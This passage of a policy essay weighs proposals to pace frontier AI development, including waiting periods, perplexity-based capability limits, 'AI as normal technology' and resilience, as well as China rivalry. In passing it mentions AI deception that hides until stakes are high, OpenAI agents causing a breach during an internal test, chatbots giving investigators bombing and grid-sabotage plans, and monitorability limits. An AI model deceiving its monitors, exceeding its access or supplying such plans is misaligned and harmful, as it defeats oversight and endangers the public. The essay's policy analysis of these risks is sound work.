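The speed limit is the most novel part. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

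Suppose a laboratory needs 180 days to turn one model into a better one. A required 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the laboratory could produce twelve generations a year without a wait, about eight with the 14-day wait, and only three with the 90-day wait. Even if the work took no time at all, the 90-day wait would limit it to about four. A fixed delay therefore slows development relatively little at today's speeds and most when the cycle is fastest.

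But the rule limits how often new models join the research, not how much each one improves on the last. The previous model could keep working during the wait. A company might also make fewer, larger jumps, and someone would have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier.

Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks because it could not yet align the new generation or protect its weights as well as it thought necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No safety incident prompted the delay, and he says Anthropic will extend it if necessary. Freedom Bunker reports that the company is also holding back general releases of new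 frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but Amodei hoped for a year or two, and six weeks is only about a tenth of one year.

### Limits based on perplexity

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it, and ordinary tests go out of date as models master them. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed a longer-lasting measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, based on how well a model predicts text.

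A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a test text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the actual token in position i. The log-perplexity is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and the perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both. If a model gives one correct token 50% and the next 25%, L is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

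Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal computer code. The middle column converts them on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
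| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

He worries that a jump like the one in mathematics could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that nobody crosses until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

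Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself:

- Developers test on different texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Close to it, small improvements in the score will go with larger leaps in intelligence.

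Perplexity's omission of later training matters most for safety. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025. Pachocki proposes using perplexity together with other measurements, but then a limit may depend largely on those other measurements.

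The problem of comparing models from different companies looks easier to solve. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own base model on the same test text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so the figures are comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that others could report bits per byte, which measures prediction per unit of raw text and so does not depend on how the text is split. OpenAI's private code would still be a poor public standard, since most outsiders cannot check the result. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

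Eight days later Altman and Brockman made the measure part of a larger proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence that could rise as safety techniques improve and humans become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. Altman and Brockman complain that they now make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and cite OpenAI's costly pause in September as an example.

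Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both want developers to earn the right to continue development, but they differ on who decides. According to Diario TI, Amodei relies on the law, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories that gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's proposal does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

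### Objections and replies

A careful company that takes the lead may speed up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives a company more power to raise others' standards. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety, and because Amodei admits that a company can influence standards from second place.

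RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the strategy with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. If q is the chance that Anthropic gets there first, the overall chance of a good outcome when Anthropic takes part is 0.6 + 0.2q. At q = 0.3 that is 66%, compared with 60% if Anthropic stays out. But this calculation holds only if Anthropic's presence doesn't change the others' 60%. If competition with Anthropic makes everyone hurry and lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points whoever wins, the total falls to 56%, and Anthropic would have done better to stay out.

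Pacing is a better reply than the "Race to the Top" alone, because a limit on every laboratory would let a careful one keep its influence while losing less ground to its rivals. Pacing depends on the other laboratories taking part. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had endorsed the September essay.

thezvi also objects that Amodei asserts that developers can build AI safely without explaining why he believes it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but does not say how it would find out, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier pledge to pause. His strongest evidence is that current models teach researchers a lot. This supports the claim that extra time would be useful, but a field can learn quickly and still be far from a solution.

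Requiring proven safeguards before each advance is a more complete answer, because nobody has to know beforehand that alignment will succeed. If the safeguards never became good enough, development would stop at the threshold, much as MIRI wants. The two sides would then differ mainly over where the first threshold lies and who decides whether the safeguards are proven. At present, that would largely be the companies, or officials who do not yet have the powers Amodei wants to give them. A threshold also protects people only if the models below it are safe to build and study, which MIRI would not assume.

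Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In June, when Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro suggested a temporary slowdown, David Sacks replied that they wanted the government "to save us from... you". According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's first public share sale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

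The company has since announced a delay, so it may now be giving something up to match its rhetoric. Outsiders can't easily tell how much, however. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later training anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham on this scale. OpenAI gave up something more visible when it published its perplexity scores, because rivals can now see how its pretraining is going.

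The companies' interests also depend on the proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, warns that only firms with large legal teams could comply with the rules, which would let the leaders keep competitors out. That worry is reasonable for audits and licensed testing, since large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily. It applies less to a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, since a company still catching up would have no such model and could use the time to close the gap.

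## The case that AI is a normal technology

Halts, waiting periods and capability limits all restrict the companies that build models. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that this is mostly the wrong place to intervene, because most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it.

"Normal" here includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that "we're not AI skeptics". Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a new species with a future of its own. They think today's AI is a tool, that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully predict, and that governments should treat it as one. They offer this as the median outcome and admit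 they could be wrong.

### Invention, application and adoption

The argument distinguishes three stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use the products. A laboratory can advance methods suddenly, but innovation and adoption each have their own speed limits.

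Electric power is the standard example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their plants until they rebuilt them around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

Products also take time to develop, at least where mistakes can harm people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data as they drove, but this took more than two decades because engineers could only move them to harder roads gradually, as the cars got better. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed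 about two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overlook these delays partly because they watch benchmarks. The tasks that would change a profession most are often the hardest to test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards memorised law. But preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes one good, so nobody can grade it automatically.

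Amodei also believes that experiments and institutions slow progress, yet he expects a tenfold speed-up in biology. He and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how far capable AI can shorten the slow steps. Amodei expects better drugs that need smaller trials. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the missing knowledge can only come from experiments on people and organisations, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let anyone scale up those experiments quickly.

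### What the adoption figures can show

Adoption figures for generative AI seem to count against the view that AI is a normal technology, but they include many people who tried it without using it much. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults had adopted generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. However, a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in August 2024 generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

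The wider economy still looked ordinary in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI is abnormal in other ways but accepted this point. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor listed his evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*: economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

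Ordinary growth and unemployment figures are good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2030, because they could look the same shortly before a rapid change. National figures are also a poor guide to the firms where adoption should be easiest, such as AI companies, which can test code automatically, build tools for their own staff and use a new model without waiting for a customer. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

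Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster invention does not by itself speed up the later stages. This argument works well for jobs and growth, but less well for dangers that don't need wide adoption. They concede the point for one such danger, misuse, writing in their reply to Thompson that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse therefore has to rest on defences.

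### Capability without power

MIRI's argument assumes that an AI system could win against humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that premise by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their case does not depend on the common doubt that present methods can reach superintelligence. But they deny that capability automatically brings power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it does, so they concentrate on giving the system good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power.

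They also think the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided human is wrong. Humans became powerful by using tools, with hardly any biological change, and they will have AI as a tool too, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people working with AI.

Chess is a problem for this idea, because a grandmaster paired with a modern chess program does best by accepting whatever move the program suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess, because in most, either speed matters little or chance limits how well anyone can do. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their test for persuasion is demanding enough that getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity wouldn't count for much, since people often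 give money away without being manipulated.

The comparison also assumes that people working with AI can judge its output. The finance minister whose ministry lets AI write its budget has the best tools available but still can't tell a good budget from a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor see a version of this danger, and warn that requiring human approval for every AI decision would lead people to approve decisions without checking them, or put the firm that required it at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

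### Control by ordinary engineering

Their alternative uses methods from fields that already deal with unreliable machines, and these methods don't require anyone to know an AI system's goals. For example, a company could let an AI agent pay its bills but only to approved suppliers, a restriction that follows what security engineers call least privilege. Small payments would go through at once, while large ones would need a person's approval. Staff could reverse any payment within a day, an automatic breaker would stop the agent if daily spending jumped, and auditors would check a sample of payments each month.

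Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. They also expect companies to want control, because error-prone systems are bad for business. Among self-driving firms, for example, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They give social media as a counterexample, since companies there arguably neglected safety and still prospered, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm.

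Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar process of earning trust to deal with misalignment. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. This process could miss a system that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it.

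That reply may be right, but it replaces a claim about how organisations behave with one about how good detection is. The Hugging Face breach also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on deployment, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test. But stricter limits on what the agents could reach are the sort of ordinary engineering that the two researchers recommend.

### Why they would not base policy on extinction odds

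A common way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by its probability, then compare the result with the cost of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor say this method fails for human extinction from AI because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past cases and no precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Even one careful person's estimate can vary widely, as Carlsmith's range of about 1% to about 40% shows.

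"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The paper argues that governments should fund similar research on AI before restricting anyone, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

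This is a fair objection to false precision, but it doesn't remove the need to make decisions under uncertainty. AI companies keep building while researchers study the risk, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't change while astronomers observe it. A prediction about the median outcome also doesn't rule out the worst outcomes. Someone could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still think a 5% chance of disaster justifies great caution.

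Narayanan and Kapoor's own test for a policy is that it should help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be false. Better research, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers all pass. Encouraging companies to release powerful models openly does not, because, as they acknowledge, it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such measures cautiously, which makes sense only if one thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely.

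### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, regardless of who causes the harm or what tool they use. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI. They don't expect resilience to develop by itself. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise observe that societies usually adapt to new technologies over time, as Britain did in reducing pedestrian accidents, but adapt better with deliberate planning.

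Software security is the most developed example in the May 2026 reply. For years anyone has been able to download a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match. Criminals can use them too, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because a software company can run them with full access to its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor think language models are a real improvement on such tools but may not require a different kind of policy.

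After a flaw is found, however, someone has to write and distribute a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 30 fixes a month, and AI raises the number of flaws found in its systems each month from 10 to 100. Then 70 more flaws go unfixed every month, and an attacker may need only one. Narayanan and Kapoor say hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

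Hurrying can also cause problems. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #195* described another rise in computer failures that organisations insisted were not attacks, and that some blamed on the need to patch quickly.

For biological weapons, the same approach targets the steps after an attacker has the information, when he still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which may stop an attacker whether he learned his plan from a chatbot or a textbook. thezvi noted in *AI #196* in November that the United States now has a national policy for such screening. Biology is still harder to defend than software because nobody can patch the human body overnight, so resilience against a pandemic has to work mostly before a pathogen is released.

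Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI is hard to sustain because the main techniques for building it are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain control, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If a cheaper training method then appeared, the restrictions would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

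In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. But she does not think it follows that strict control over access is the only answer.

Thompson's main objection is that AI develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee. A hospital can't prepare specifically for an attack that nobody has imagined, although backups and spare capacity help against many kinds of attack. Delay would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and a waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would provide about a few months. So pacing and resilience are less opposed than the argument about nonproliferation suggests, provided that someone uses the time to fix weaknesses.

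The biggest weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policy, as they admit, is that nobody might carry it out. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not good at. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily than repair the security of thousands of hospitals. According to Kornbluh, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid from four leading chatbots, spending under 12 hours on each attempt. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model's refusals are a brittle defence, and it means that the other defences already matter.

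### What would count against the view

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, its critic included. That may explain the readership, but it doesn't test the argument. Several observations would:

- Organisations quickly hand consequential decisions to AI wherever the law allows it. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such case by April 2025, and they call the rate of adoption a key figure to watch.
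- AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
- Attackers keep gaining on defenders even after governments have paid for better defences. If governments never pay, the damage would discredit the politics more than the theory.
- Systems pass a long series of low-stakes trials and then cause serious harm on purpose, without the developer's tests having given any warning.
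- AI research automates itself and produces a sudden jump in capability.

Narayanan accepts the last of these explicitly. In a conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that no milestone reached inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In the title of an essay published in August, listed in *At a glance*, he and Kapoor say that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research on AI. The word "yet" is a concession, because their forecast of decades of gradual change now depends partly on how long agents remain unable to do this research.

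### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Emily Bender, a linguist, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, are much more doubtful about what AI can do. They think talk of extinction advertises the technology and draws attention away from the people it already harms, such as badly paid data workers and people misjudged by biased systems.

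*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this claim into two steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment, which must then distract from present harms. A simpler alternative to the first step is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The second step doesn't necessarily follow, since companies also worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. A version about company executives is stronger, because executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

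In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, complains that Amodei has transfixed Washington with apocalyptic warnings and proposed that AI companies police themselves. She points out that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to these companies. Amodei has since called for binding law, so her description of his plan is out of date. Her point about existing law still holds, and it fits the view that ordinary institutions can control AI.

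Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in 2025. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. If the distraction claim were correct, headlines about catastrophe should have reduced concern about harms such as bias or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

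The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a frightening headline pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. They can't show what years of such headlines do, and they don't cover institutions, where attention is limited. A member of the public can worry about two risks at once, but a grant-maker that spends money on one has less for the other. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

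Recent politics offers some evidence that concern about extinction has not crowded out other concerns about AI. US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the extinction statement. The writer Jasmine Sun, speaking in Schneider's *ModelTalk*, thinks that after the Hugging Face breach public anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled agents, and that much of the American left stopped suspecting that AI risk was company marketing. Her account is one observer's impression of a few weeks in 2026. A proper test would track research grants, legislative hearings and enforcement cases over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew.

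## The case that slowing down is the greater danger

Narayanan and Kapoor think most limits on AI developers are unnecessary. Other opponents argue that such limits would do serious harm because people would die waiting for cures, China would take the lead, and power would end up with a few companies and the officials who supervise them. Some also argue that the safest models are those anyone can download. This argument is awkward for people who fear China, because developers there could download the models too.

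Few of these opponents deny the risk altogether. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said in May 2025 that a superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were exaggerating it without evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic profile, quotes him on his "biggest worry", that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. Sacks objects mainly to Amodei's remedies and motives.

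### Lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventable deaths caused by holding AI back are "a form of murder". Economists have long argued that delays by drug regulators cause deaths too. These deaths are harder to see than those caused by a harmful drug, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner.

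Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a new model would cut the search for an effective drug from three years to one. Trials and manufacturing then take another six years. If the model's release is subject to a required three-month wait, patients get the drug after seven and a quarter years instead of seven. That makes the whole process less than 4% longer, but 25,000 people die in those three months.

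This example assumes that everything except the model was ready. If the trial clinics were already full, the drug would have had to wait anyway, and the three months might have made no difference. Slow real-world testing would also limit the gain, as Narayanan argues in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Even Amodei, who expects a tenfold speed-up in biology, has written that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", a line recently quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

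The argument is therefore strongest where progress depends most on having the newest model, as it might in designing a drug. It is weaker for a clinic that hasn't yet adopted last year's models, since a slowdown would leave those available. For poor countries, price may matter more than the latest gains in ability. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Chinese models cost up to 30 times less to run than American ones.

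Holding back a finished model does more direct harm than postponing the training of a future one. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of Amodei's November essay, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. The delay kept most programmers outside the company from using it to find flaws in their own software, though it also stopped most criminals from using it to find the same flaws. A fair assessment of delay has to include the harm it prevents. Andreessen doesn't count any because he thinks the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a category error. Anyone who gives such a disaster even a small probability has to consider both the deaths that delay causes and those it might prevent.

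Faster AI progress might also speed up safety research, which would make a delay less useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that automated research would help greatly but says the AI systems doing it would still need enough time at each stage before anyone built the next systems.

### Losing the lead to China

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, President Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, the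 country would lose the race to China.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, gave the same advice when he said "Run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Trump told Huang in a live phone call that the fears were "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

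The administration was less united than these remarks suggest. Trump also accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). His chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible" in an interview quoted in The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*. Before the end of the month, the White House had agreed on a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies and an incident hotline with China.

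The risk of a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead, and estimates differ. Amodei says US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The gap looks much smaller on one ranking of models, the Respan Index. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That result doesn't show that the two countries are level. Astra dates from September, and by early December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, so even a tie with the older model would put Moonshot about two months behind on whatever the index measures. A model can also do worse on new work than on familiar tests. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. If so, public rankings understate the American lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back comparable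 models.

Some of China's progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Anthropic says people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba tried to copy Claude's abilities through 151 million exchanges.

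Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind only American laboratories, so the size of their lead over Chinese laboratories matters a great deal. A 90-day wait could set them back up to three months, less whatever progress they made in the meantime with their older models. A twelve-month lead would last through three such waits, but a single wait could eliminate a two-month lead. However, Chinese laboratories would also slow down if they depend heavily on copying, because they would have fewer new abilities to copy.

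Amodei accepts much of the argument about rivalry with China. He thinks American companies should slow down only as far as their lead allows. Besides limits on chip sales, he wants to keep chipmaking machines from China and act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Security can matter as much as speed, since a spy who steals a model's weights eliminates the lead at once. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to protect its weights, so slowing down may help preserve an advantage over China in that respect.

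Trump's slogan also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Letting an authoritarian state build AI first would be very dangerous if AI is a powerful tool that reliably obeys its owner, and Amodei gives this danger as one of his reasons for rejecting a full stop. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. In Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), Altman says no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness and asks the government to help with international coordination.

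### What Google's releases show about rivals

Competition inside the United States raises a similar problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to another American company. After the November essay, critics pointed to Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had just told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

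The interview supports a narrower claim than the one in the critics' jokes about Google racing ahead. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu did not explain how Google uses self-improvement. He also credited investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change. He did not mean that Gemini now builds its successors alone, and he said Google would keep human oversight because of the danger of losing control.

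Someone who wants to keep people in charge could support or oppose a slowdown, and Kavukcuoglu is not on record as doing either. Hassabis's support for pacing does not settle the question, because Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of Google DeepMind in August, before the September essay. The releases do show that Anthropic cannot count on its rivals to wait.

### Rules that protect the largest firms

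Sacks calls the proposed system of testing and approval "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects a backlog of models waiting for tests, and points out that federal agencies can take years to approve new drugs and aircraft. If an agency tested one model at a time and each test took a month, Google's four recent releases would take four months. An agency with enough staff could test several at once, but someone would have to fund it and hire those staff before the law took effect.

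The charge of regulatory capture goes further, because it concerns who would benefit from regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, when bootleggers who profited from the ban helped sincere campaigners against alcohol. He counted the heads of AI companies who seek protection from competitors among the bootleggers. According to Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has likewise told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel.

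The word "cartel" refers to a real legal problem. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate would need an exemption from antitrust law. Competitors normally break that law when they agree to produce less, because customers may pay more and get less. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting one waiting period for all the companies, so that they would not have to negotiate it themselves.

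Trump and Sacks disagree about how regulation would affect the industry's leaders. Trump asked when they had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks the rules would protect them. A law could hurt some large companies and help others, but it could not both bankrupt the leaders and protect their position. Whether Sacks is right depends on which companies would bear the costs, and most start-ups would not be covered by either California's law or a waiting period for frontier models.

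The market is also concentrated without such rules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Almost any newcomer that could raise a similar sum could afford an audit. A developer that got close to the frontier on a small budget would have more reason to worry about the rules, especially if they assumed that every company could keep its model on its own servers.

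Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who attacked Amodei's November essay, is at least as worried about the state. In Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores how to keep regulators trustworthy once they have the power to shut it down. Amodei has discussed abuse of state power elsewhere, and Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, lists Amodei's proposals for limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protection and a right for citizens to use AI in dealing with the state. But none of these would stop an official from blocking a company's model for political reasons.

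Anthropic's experience suggests that the danger is real. The Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk, one of its more advanced models was temporarily banned, and Trump has boasted that his administration stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. All this happened without the licensing law that Le Pogam fears. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, though a vague one would give them another way to put pressure on companies.

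Sacks's alternative is for companies frightened by their own models to slow down voluntarily. He told them to stop pretending they needed permission, and pointed out that they could face enormous product-liability claims after a cyberattack. Anthropic has since delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what it can pay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from a share sale in November, while Amodei's botnet scenario involves hundreds of billions in damage, and no court could compensate people killed in a pandemic.

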